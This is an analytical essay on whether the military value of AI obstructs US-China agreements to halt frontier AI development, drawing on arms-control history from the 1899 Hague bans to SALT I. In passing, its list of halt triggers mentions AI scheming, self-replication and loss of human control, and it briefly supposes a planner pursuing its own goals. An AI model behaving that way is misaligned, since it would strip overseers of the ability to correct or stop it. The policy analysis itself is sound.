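# Military value as an obstacle to agreements that would halt AI development

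## Halt agreements, triggers and military value

A halt agreement is an agreement between states to stop training or developing AI models beyond some limit. So far such agreements exist only as drafts, which researchers and campaigners have been writing since about 2023. They worry that future frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, could help people build weapons of mass destruction, or that humans could lose the ability to correct or stop them. In an early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and took some of its principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

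Any such agreement needs a trigger, a condition that obliges the parties to halt once it is met. Most drafts use compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Only a handful of suppliers make advanced chips, so governments might be able to count them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for instance, proposes preventing any training run above a critical amount of compute. No one knows what that amount should be. Among the proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the level at which international rules would begin ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre), the compute needed to reach a given score on one standard image-recognition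 test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. For that reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines limits on training with restrictions on research.

The alternative is to use trigger capabilities, which are abilities, such as skilled hacking, whose appearance in an AI model sets off the duty to halt. In the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, compute only determines which models are audited. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must open it to auditors from an AI safety institute, a public body that tests models. The auditors run evaluations (set tasks that measure a particular ability) and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) at intervals during development, with at least partial access to the model's inner workings. If they find the risk unacceptable, the states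 that signed must make sure development pauses. The treaty would need the United States and China as members, and it would "ideally" cover military models as well as civilian ones.

Much depends on the tests, but changing the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might do harm. Righetti, one of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review, adds that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but passing does not necessarily mean it is dangerous. A model may answer hard questions about biology and still be no use to an amateur who wants to make a pathogen. Righetti favours tests that would leave policymakers in no doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Others would require developers to prove that their models are safe. Ambiguous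 results are also a political problem between rival states, because a government that wants to continue training will dispute them.

The capabilities that come up most often as triggers are these:

- Cyber attack: finding flaws in software and writing the code that exploits them, up to breaking into a whole network without human help.
- Automated AI research: AI systems doing the research that produces stronger AI systems.
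- Strategic planning: pursuing a goal through many steps over a long period, against opponents who react.
- Biological weapons uplift: the extra ability that a model gives a person to make or spread a pathogen.
- Self-replication: a model copying itself to other computers and keeping the copies running.
- Loss of control: a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

Loss of control fits awkwardly in the list because it is a situation, not an ability. By the time an auditor could observe it, a halt might come too late, so a trigger would have to rely on warning signs. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists scheming, self-replication, skill at AI development and offensive cyber skill among these signs. The last two are also abilities a defence ministry might pay for.

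### The argument from military value

Military value is what a weapon or capability adds to a state's power to fight, deter or gather intelligence. The argument that military value will block a halt agreement has four steps.

1. Negotiators choose a capability as a trigger because it is powerful enough to do great harm.
2. States want powerful capabilities, for their military value.
3. A halt asks each state to forgo more of such a capability on the understanding that its rival will do the same.
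4. Each state fears that the rival will keep what it gives up. So both refuse, or they sign a text with a military exemption, a clause that leaves defence and national security activities outside it.

A state gives up less in the third step than it might seem. A halt on development prevents a state from building its next model. Unless the agreement also bans use, a government that already has a model able to break into networks could keep it, and would fear the successor its rival might be training in secret.

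The second step has good historical support. Lamberth and Scharre write that states resist limits on any weapon that works well or gives a decisive advantage, even when it can cause great suffering. Their best example is that most governments have renounced chemical weapons, while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. They attribute the difference to military value and conclude that arms control mostly succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable.

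But a capability can be powerful without being useful to a state. Biological uplift is the most likely example. A model that brings a novice up to the level of a trained microbiologist adds little for a government that already employs microbiologists, and it greatly increases the number of people that government has to worry about. James Fearon makes a related point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House. Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would let one nuclear power safely disarm another, and expects the main threat to come from individuals and small groups who gain access to weapons of mass destruction.

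A state that trusts its engineers to control a potentially useful AI system will want it, even if controlling it is impossible. An army gains nothing from a planner that pursues its own goals, or from a program that copies itself onto machines at home as readily as abroad, but the obstacle to an agreement depends on what governments believe about such systems. Lamberth and Scharre warn that claims of superhuman precision and reliability, even when unfounded, can make officials less willing to see an application as dangerous.

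The fourth step fails if each side can see what the other is doing and has time to react.

### Two dilemmas and the problem of breakout

Political scientists have named two kinds of trap in that last step. The first is a security dilemma, which arises when the measures one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. The other state responds in kind, the first sees the response as a threat, and both end up less secure, though neither wanted a fight. Hacking ability is a clear example, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can fix them will find the same flaws in a rival's copy, and the rival cannot tell which use the model's owner intends.

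Mistaken beliefs can drive this spiral as well as true ones. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that fear of a rival's coming breakthrough could prompt a preventive attack even if the breakthrough were a technical fantasy. The contributors disagree about the remedy. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger comes from a long period of ambiguity before very advanced AI arrives, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage blames the speed, which leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. A halt would directly address Brundage's worry, but it would address Kreps's only if it came with enough openness for each side to see where the other stood. A halt that nobody could check might prolong the ambiguity.

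The prisoner's dilemma concerns the reward for cheating. In the usual version, the police hold two accomplices in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each is better off informing whatever the other does, so both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. In the AI version, two states choose between halting AI development and continuing. A state that continues gains a lead if its rival halts and avoids falling behind if its rival continues. Both therefore continue, although each would have preferred that both halt.

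The trap depends on how the players rank the outcomes. If a government comes to think that racing ahead alone would mean building a system nobody can control, carrying on while its rival halts is no longer its best result. If the rival thinks the same, the only problem left between them is trust. Repeated dealings between states also matter. James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found, in Lamberth and Scharre's summary, that reciprocity was the key to compliance. He concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare," and violations by one side almost always brought violations by the other.

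A threat to respond in kind deters only if there is time to carry it out. A breakout is a party's secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limit, and the response window is the time a state has to detect and answer it before losing its position. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) offers a way to estimate this window, though its scenario involves an outsider catching up rather than a member cheating. In that scenario, a state that has not signed acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and begins to build the data centre. The fastest planned schedule for a very large data centre is 12 months, and the quickest construction of any frontier data centre to date took about four. Finke therefore recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal from the agreement, so that the signatories would have time to stay ahead of the newcomer. A breakout through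 better algorithms, on chips a state already owns, would require no construction.

### Five tests

Whether rivals will give something up therefore depends on more than its usefulness. Five tests make it possible to compare cases as different as poison gas and automated AI research.

The obstacle to a halt agreement begins with AI's military value to a state, which depends on what that state would gain given the forces it already has. Fear can offset that value, but only when both rivals are afraid, because a danger that frightens only one gives the other a bargaining advantage. Strong fear can lead governments to make large concessions. Finke observes that governments convinced of the nuclear danger accepted inspections by an international agency, an unprecedented degree of outside control.

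Whether states will agree to a halt also depends on which one leads at the time, because a halt tends to preserve their ranking. The leader may welcome that or may refuse to stop while ahead, and the trailing state has reason to distrust an agreement that would keep it behind. Finke thinks the incentives to sign may be sensitive to the size of the gap.

Cheating on an AI agreement is also hard to detect. A "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one. Lamberth and Scharre point out that where the difference lies in software, a state could simply update it after the inspectors left. Closer inspection is risky because whatever reveals compliance may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI sits in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so entangled, and often so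 alike, that checking a limit would require access to both military and economic secrets. Chips and data centres are easier to monitor, which is much of the appeal of compute limits.

The last test is whether the agreement still allows a substitute. States readily gave up bullets that leave glass in the body because ordinary bullets worked as well. But a substitute that makes an agreement easy to sign can also mean that it has little effect. Finke notes that under a cap on training compute, models would keep improving through better data and algorithms, so the cap would slow AI development without halting it.

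### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China, the two states whose consent matters most, are months apart in model quality and much further apart in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April.

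In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in one ranking of front-end coding. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the release upset Washington's estimate that America led by six to 12 months. But Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in hacking tests. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, enough for the institutes to judge it capable of attacking small, weakly defended systems on its own. The gap in cyber skill had already been narrowing. According to the British institute's figures in Import AI (2026), the two leading open-weight models,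 both Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to 10 months through most of 2025.

By autumn, measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI conflicted. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. Later the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, revised its index so that 60 percent of it relied on private questions or withheld answers. On the revised index, the best American model scored 58 and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. The lead of closed models over open ones grew from three points to 12. Only the tests had changed, so the wider lead is as much evidence about the older, more public benchmarks as about China.

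The US lead over China is less disputed in hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Huawei, China's main hope for domestic chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia this year. Smuggled chips may make up a third of what China had by the end of 2025, but estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million units of a standard Nvidia chip. That uncertainty alone would make a compute limit harder to verify.

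Washington is trying to widen the gap. A licensing rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. If Moonshot loses that access, it expects to go from six months to a year or more between major releases, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The curbs also strengthen Beijing's incentive to develop its own chips, according to experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

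The US and Chinese governments may have different goals for AI. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services, not to build human-level general AI. Chan added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both governments have voiced concern about the technology's risks.

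A lead of seven months also sets a rough upper limit on the time American intelligence would have to detect a violation and the government would have to respond. If the United States halted and Chinese developers secretly continued at their past pace, they would catch up in about seven months, or later if the new chip rules slow them down. For China, the same halt would mean staying in second place with a tenth of the world's AI compute.

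## Weapons limits since 1899 and the weight of military value

In 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, the main military powers agreed to ban three new weapons: bullets that expand in the body, shells that spread poison gas, and explosives dropped from balloons. Armies have mostly kept to the ban on expanding bullets, but by 1915 they were gassing each other's trenches and bombing cities from airships. Three studies that try to explain why some bans hold and others fail disagree on much, but all rank the weapon's usefulness as the most important factor or close to it.

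### Desirability and feasibility

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) gives the most detailed account and is an earlier, longer version of the argument in the article by Lamberth and Scharre. They count an agreement as a success if it restrains what states do, whether or not anyone signed a treaty. Its chances depend on how much states want it (desirability) and whether it could work in practice (feasibility).

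Desirability depends on how a state's wish to keep a weapon compares with its wish to deny the weapon to its enemies. Military value makes a limit less desirable, and it is greater when no other weapon can do the same job. Perceived horribleness makes a limit more desirable. It covers wounds worse than are needed to defeat a soldier, weapons that cannot spare civilians, and weapons that threaten the political order or make a crisis more likely to turn into war. The perception need not be logical, and Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is not obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed.

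Feasibility has four parts. The first is clarity, meaning that every state knows what is prohibited. Second, states must be able to comply, which is hard when commanders are under fire and bombs miss their targets. Third, they must be able to verify that others are complying, through inspectors or their own satellites and spies. Fourth, limits are more feasible when fewer states have to agree. Legal form hardly matters, because states have broken binding treaties and kept unwritten understandings. In wartime, states hold back mainly because of reciprocity, as Morrow's study found.

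Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Their verdicts fall into five groups:

| Outcome | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, wholly or for the most part | 24 | Expanding bullets, blinding lasers, weapons on the moon |
| Mixed | 5 | Incendiary weapons, exports of missile technology |
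| Short-lived, or collapsed later | 6 | Bombing from balloons, the size of navies |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, submarine attacks on merchant ships |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows |

Of the 41 known outcomes, 24 were successes, which is a better record than arms control usually gets credit for. But several of the successes cover places where nobody had yet put weapons, such as Antarctica, the moon and the seabed. Three entries left a weapon legal and only regulated its use. Of these, the rules on submarines and the early rules on mines failed, and the rules on incendiary weapons had mixed results.

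### Two other accounts

Crootof (2015), a legal scholar, looks only at outright bans and finds eight traits that seem to help them succeed. Two are that the weapon causes needless suffering and that it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Crootof doubts that a claim of needless suffering helps much by itself, since campaigners have made it about nearly every weapon they opposed. A ban also has better prospects if the weapon is ineffective, if another weapon can do the same job, if the text is clear and narrow, if an earlier rule exists to build on, if the public cares, and if enough of the right states commit to it. The last trait is nearly circular, since it amounts to saying that bans succeed when states want them. More usefully, Crootof observes that most failed bans targeted extremely effective weapons that no other weapon of the time could replace.

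Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, proposes six criteria for how readily a weapon can be regulated. The most important is effectiveness, which he divides into the power to win a war and the power to reach enemies who were previously out of reach. Incendiary weapons, for example, cause dreadful burns, and campaigners have fought them for decades, but armies have kept the right to use them against soldiers because they get into bunkers and trenches as few other weapons can. Weapons also resist regulation when armies have already deployed them widely, when ordinary field hospitals can treat the wounds, and when they upset the existing order. Medieval popes banned the crossbow, with which a peasant could kill a knight, but the ban failed completely. A bad public reputation makes a weapon easier to regulate. Novelty, the sixth criterion,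 has made some weapons easier to regulate and others harder.

The two accounts seem to conflict on partial limits. Watts finds that states which refuse to ban a widely deployed weapon will sometimes accept rules on its use. Scharre and Lamberth find that rules on use tend to collapse in war, while complete bans hold up better. Both can be right if governments are more willing to sign partial limits than complete bans, and also more willing to break them. A halt agreement with a military exemption would be a partial limit. It would be easier to sign than a complete halt, but probably worth less.

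### Balloons and bombers

The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons was to last five years. Delegates feared for undefended towns because bombs dropped from balloons could not be aimed, but they expected steerable airships to be more accurate and did not want to ban them permanently. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany, Japan and Russia, all parties to the first version, did not ratify the second. Britain had stayed out of the original ban but supported renewal because it had begun to worry that aircraft would undermine its navy. The suffering that bombs would cause was the same as in 1899, but each government's view of who would gain from them had changed.

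A separate rule of 1907 prohibited attacks on undefended towns by any means. A month into the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. When Britain and Germany went to war again in 1939, each tried for almost a year to avoid bombing the other's cities. On August 24, 1940, several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany began the Blitz.

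Military value does not fully explain why the restraint on bombing cities collapsed. Scharre and Lamberth judge that the bombing was largely ineffective, because civilian morale did not break, and both governments dreaded it. The restraint collapsed anyway because it was easy to violate by accident. Factories and railways stood in the middle of cities, and bombers could not hit them without also hitting the city around them.

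### Submarines

Maritime law had long required a warship to warn a merchant vessel before sinking it and to get its crew to safety. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 applied the same duties to submarines, although the First World War had already shown that these duties were badly suited to them. A submarine relies on stealth. Once it surfaces to give a warning, even a lightly armed freighter can shoot at it or ram it. Submarines also have no room for another ship's crew.

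On September 3, 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rules against sinking merchant ships without warning. But Britain armed its merchant ships, which could also radio a submarine's position to the nearest warship. Within weeks, Germany allowed attacks without warning on some of them. The US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

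Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked better than rules on their use. That may be so, but other governments refused a ban when Russia proposed one in 1899 and again when Britain did in the early 1920s. Britain had the world's largest surface fleet and the most to lose from submarines, while countries with weaker fleets had good reason to want them.

### Poison gas in two wars

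The gas ban of 1899 covered only projectiles. On April 22, 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it towards the French lines. Germany pointed out that it had fired no shells. A few months later Britain tried the same method at Loos, where the wind turned and blew the gas back over British troops. Both sides kept using gas despite the danger to their own soldiers, and improved the delivery by firing it from artillery and mortars. By the end of the war they had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead.

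The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, though many states reserved the right to retaliate. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, but almost none of it reached a battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth give several reasons. Experience had shown that gas would not decide a battle between prepared armies. "No gas" was also a simple rule that enemies could follow without negotiating, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out. Most of all, each side expected the other to reply in kind.

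Fear of retaliation is the best-supported explanation for why states have refrained from using gas, because it also accounts for the exceptions. Japan used gas against China, which had none. Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust but never used it meaningfully against armies that could retaliate. Decades later, Bashar al-Assad used it on Syrians who could not respond in kind.

### Blinding lasers

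The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging case for people hoping to stop a technology early. In 1995, before any army had used such lasers in combat, states banned them in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on particularly injurious or indiscriminate arms. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, 110 states had ratified the protocol by July 2024.

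The Red Cross had campaigned hard against blinding lasers, comparing them to the gas that blinded soldiers in 1918. Two such lasers had come on the market early in 1995, which made it harder for governments to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

But armies gave up very little under the ban. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Soldiers may still use dazzlers, which blind temporarily and so serve much the same purpose in battle, and the protocol does not prohibit blindness that results from the lawful use of other lasers. The US Army reportedly had at least ten laser weapons in development when the negotiators met. According to Watts, engineers had designed such systems mainly to defeat optical sensors, so a ban on blinding soldiers did not affect their main purpose.

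### A limit on battleships

States have sometimes agreed to limit weapons they considered important. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which every major navy prized. Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France fixed the total tonnage of their largest warships in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75. They wanted to avoid a ruinous building race that would leave them ranked in the same order as before. The treaty had no inspectors, presumably because nobody could build a battleship in secret.

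The Washington Naval Treaty and its successors limited navies for 14 years. They failed because Japan had resented from the start being allowed a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States. In the mid-1930s it walked out of talks on renewal and let the limits expire. A halt to AI development could give China a similar grievance if it held China to a lower rank.

### The ban on anti-personnel mines

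An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near, even long after the war has ended. The 1980 convention required armies to keep mines away from towns and to mark or record minefields. Many armies ignored the rules, and some laid mines to hurt civilians. By the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries.

In 1992 six non-governmental organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They first sought a ban through the 1980 convention, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At a conference in 1995 only 14 states spoke in favour of a ban. The campaigners and sympathetic governments then went outside the convention. In October 1996, 75 states met in Ottawa, where Canada challenged them to return within a year and negotiate a treaty. In 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits the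 use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. By 2022 it had 164 members, including most of Europe, Africa and Latin America, and they had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty commit "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, but the treaty's definition excludes mines meant for vehicles, even those with a device that kills anyone who tampers with them. Scharre and Lamberth admire this drafting because the ban was worded as absolute, which helped to stigmatise the weapon, while the concessions that governments insisted on were placed in the definition.

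The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Watts observes that these three had invested most heavily in mines. The United States was among the first to call for a ban, and Crootof thinks it might have joined if the other negotiators had granted it certain exceptions. It wanted more time to replace the mines that protected South Korea, and permission to keep the anti-personnel mines it packed with anti-tank mines to stop soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines. It also argued that "smart" mines, which destroy or disable themselves after a while, do not threaten civilians indiscriminately. Russia and China have both described mines as a way to defend long borders.

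The treaty still affected US behaviour. In 2014 the United States promised to stop producing or acquiring the banned mines and not to use them outside the Korean Peninsula. It dropped the policy in 2020, restored it in 2022, and in 2024 approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine. Rosert and Sauer, in *How not to stop the killer robots*, cite research showing that humanitarian campaigns can win agreements even against the interests of advanced military powers. The mine campaign won such an agreement, but those powers did not join it. Crootof argues that it is hard to call a ban successful if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not.

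### Why Russia's neighbours left

Russia's neighbours found that gap intolerable after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russian troops laid several types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine, and in 2023 dense Russian minefields did much to stop the Ukrainian counter-offensive. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their countries leave the treaty. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed the freedom to choose weapons that would strengthen the alliance's eastern flank. They also promised to keep respecting the laws that protect civilians in war.

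Finland announced the same decision in April. It had joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. Its prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said that leaving would give the country more ways to prepare for a changed security environment, and its president, Alexander Stubb, noted that Russia was not a party. Withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice, so the three Baltic states left on December 27, 2025, Finland on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20.

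Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a state at war withdraw until the fighting ends. In July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension.

Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said at the time of the joint recommendation that his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use anti-personnel mines. Estonia was leaving to keep the option open, not to meet an immediate need. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in and criticised Finland's decision to leave, arguing that each departure weakens the stigma on mines everywhere. The threat was severe enough to move five of the six governments to leave, but it did not make leaving unavoidable.

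Scharre and Lamberth deserve some credit for writing in 2022 that other countries might look at Ukraine and wonder whether international goodwill was worth the loss of a valuable weapon for defending their borders. But they also listed the treaty as generally successful, a judgment that soon became outdated.

### How far the pattern holds

There are three reasons to doubt that these cases establish a general rule that more useful weapons are less likely to be banned.

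The list of 44 attempts includes only weapons that somebody tried to limit, so it is not a random sample of weapons. The historian M. W. Royse noted in 1928, in a passage Crootof quotes, that the Hague conferences left high-explosive shells and torpedoes legal while condemning "perfectly useless free balloons". If the most prized weapons seldom come up for negotiation, the list understates how much military value matters. Easy cases such as demilitarizing the moon also make arms control look more successful than it is. In addition, the entries depend on one another. Six of the 24 successes concern poison, chemical weapons or biological weapons, and the modern bans among them grew out of a taboo thousands of years old.

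Hindsight is also a problem, because nobody rated the weapons' military value before the outcome was known. Scholars who agree about the outcome can still disagree about the value. Crootof treats chemical weapons as an exception to the rule, a useful weapon that states have nonetheless banned. Watts treats them as an example of the rule, a weapon that never offered enough advantage. Scharre and Lamberth argue both that gas is valuable because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, and that states kept it out of the Second World War because everyone knew it would bring no significant advantage. A theory is hard to refute when the same weapon can be counted as either valuable or not. A better test is what governments believed when they had to choose. In 1899 they assumed that gas was unimportant, and in 1915, with the war at a stalemate, Germany hoped that gas might win it.

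A weapon's military value also changes with the threat. In 1523 Henry VIII barred anyone with an income under 100 pounds a year from owning a gun. Twenty years later he went to war with France and let all males of 16 and over own one. Japan's rulers, with no serious enemy at home or abroad, let firearms fall out of use for some 250 years. When an American squadron sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853, Japan had only small cannon, more than 200 years old, to meet it. Mines followed the same pattern over a shorter period. Governments that signed the mine ban in the calm after the Cold War may have thought they no longer needed mines.

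### What the record can predict for AI

The record of weapons limits is a poor guide to the chances of a halt agreement, mainly because states have almost never attempted anything like one. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the treaties of the industrial age restricted particular weapons and left the underlying chemistry and engines alone. They compare a pledge of "no AI" in war to a 19th-century pledge of "no industrialization", which no government could have kept. A halt on development would be narrower, but it would still stop progress in a technology that hospitals and banks want as much as armies do. The success rate of limits on bullets and lasers therefore probably overstates its chances.

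Uncertainty about AI's military value could help or hinder an agreement to halt its development. Uncertainty about the value of gas helped the 1899 ban, because delegates did not think they were giving up anything essential. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) expects states to refuse a specific ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and gives uncertainty about their effectiveness as a main reason. The difference may lie in what governments expect from a technology. Those that suspect it will prove decisive tend to keep their options open, as Estonia did with mines, and many suspect this of AI. Horowitz and Macdonald, who studied why the campaign against mines succeeded, argue that many of the reasons do not apply to autonomous weapons.

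The record is more helpful on how to draft an agreement. Early limits have an advantage, because an army that does not yet depend on a weapon loses less by giving it up. But technical definitions become outdated. The 1899 gas ban covered projectiles, and Germany later released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend that bans on new weapons focus on intent, as the protocol on blinding lasers does. That advice is hard to apply to a frontier model, which has no single purpose. The usual alternative, a compute threshold, is a technical definition and would become outdated too.

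A halt between the United States and China would at least avoid the main weakness of the mine ban, since the feared rival would be a party to the agreement. It would also apply in peacetime and could start with only two signatories. Scharre and Lamberth find that even complicated rules on valuable weapons have held under these conditions, as they did for years between Washington and Moscow over nuclear missiles.

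## Nuclear missiles: limits on weapons both rivals prized

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap the launchers for their long-range nuclear missiles and to leave their own cities almost undefended against missile attack. Each country regarded these missiles as the foundation of its security, so the agreements are the best evidence that states will sometimes limit weapons they value. The agreements came 26 years after the first attempt to control nuclear weapons, which failed completely.

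### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That March a State Department committee endorsed a plan, shaped by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to put the technology under international control. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the planners thought inspections alone would not be enough. They wanted a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be far behind if the scheme collapsed.

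Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to negotiate at the UN, toughened the plan and presented it on June 14. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that reversed the order of the steps.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits | A ban on making, holding and using atomic bombs |
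| American bombs | Given up once international control was working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Means of control | In place before disarmament | Settled after the ban |
| Punishment | Swift penalties that no great power could veto | Penalties under each state's own laws, with the veto intact |

Baruch objected to the veto because he expected there to be little time to respond to a violation. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but that one that seized one of the Authority's plants might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

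The order of the steps favoured the United States. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium supplies. Under the plan, it would show both immediately, and the United States, still holding its bombs and bombers, could then decide whether to continue. The Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why America could keep making bombs through most of the process. Inspectors might also have found the sites that American bombers would need to hit.

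A fairer order might not have helped, because Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would operate within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* records that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

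The United States was in no hurry either. It had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe. Many officials also expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none on December 30, 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

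Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think parity in both nuclear and conventional forces is one of the few changes that might have, because it would have made it easier to find a bargain that required the same of both sides.

### What the superpowers limited in 1972

Parity in nuclear forces came gradually. The United States spent the 1940s and 1950s trying to lock in its nuclear lead, lost much of it during the 1960s, and then turned to arms control, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

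In 1964 the United States proposed freezing missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing numbers, with inspectors in each country to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors. American officials privately disliked inspections too, because Soviet inspectors might learn how American warheads worked. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the later talks succeeded because spy satellites had made inspectors unnecessary.

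Those talks, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), produced two agreements. One was a five-year interim agreement on offensive missiles. It froze land-based launchers at the number already built or under construction, 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It also capped missile tubes on submarines at 710 American and 950 Soviet. The United States accepted the lower numbers because it was ahead in warheads and long-range bombers, neither of which the agreement limited.

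The negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellites could see them. A silo is large and takes a long time to dig, whereas a missile can be hidden in a shed. Coe and Vaynman point out that the failed freeze would have limited the missiles themselves. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them, and a joint commission heard complaints. If one side had started digging new silos, the other would have known long before the silos held missiles.

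The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, had no end date. It banned a nationwide defence against long-range missiles. Each country could defend two places, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two countries reduced this to one place each.

### Why both gave up missile defence

A promise to stay defenceless makes sense only because of deterrence. By the early 1970s each side had enough missiles, many of them hidden in submarines, to destroy the other's cities even after a surprise attack, so neither could attack without expecting ruin in return.

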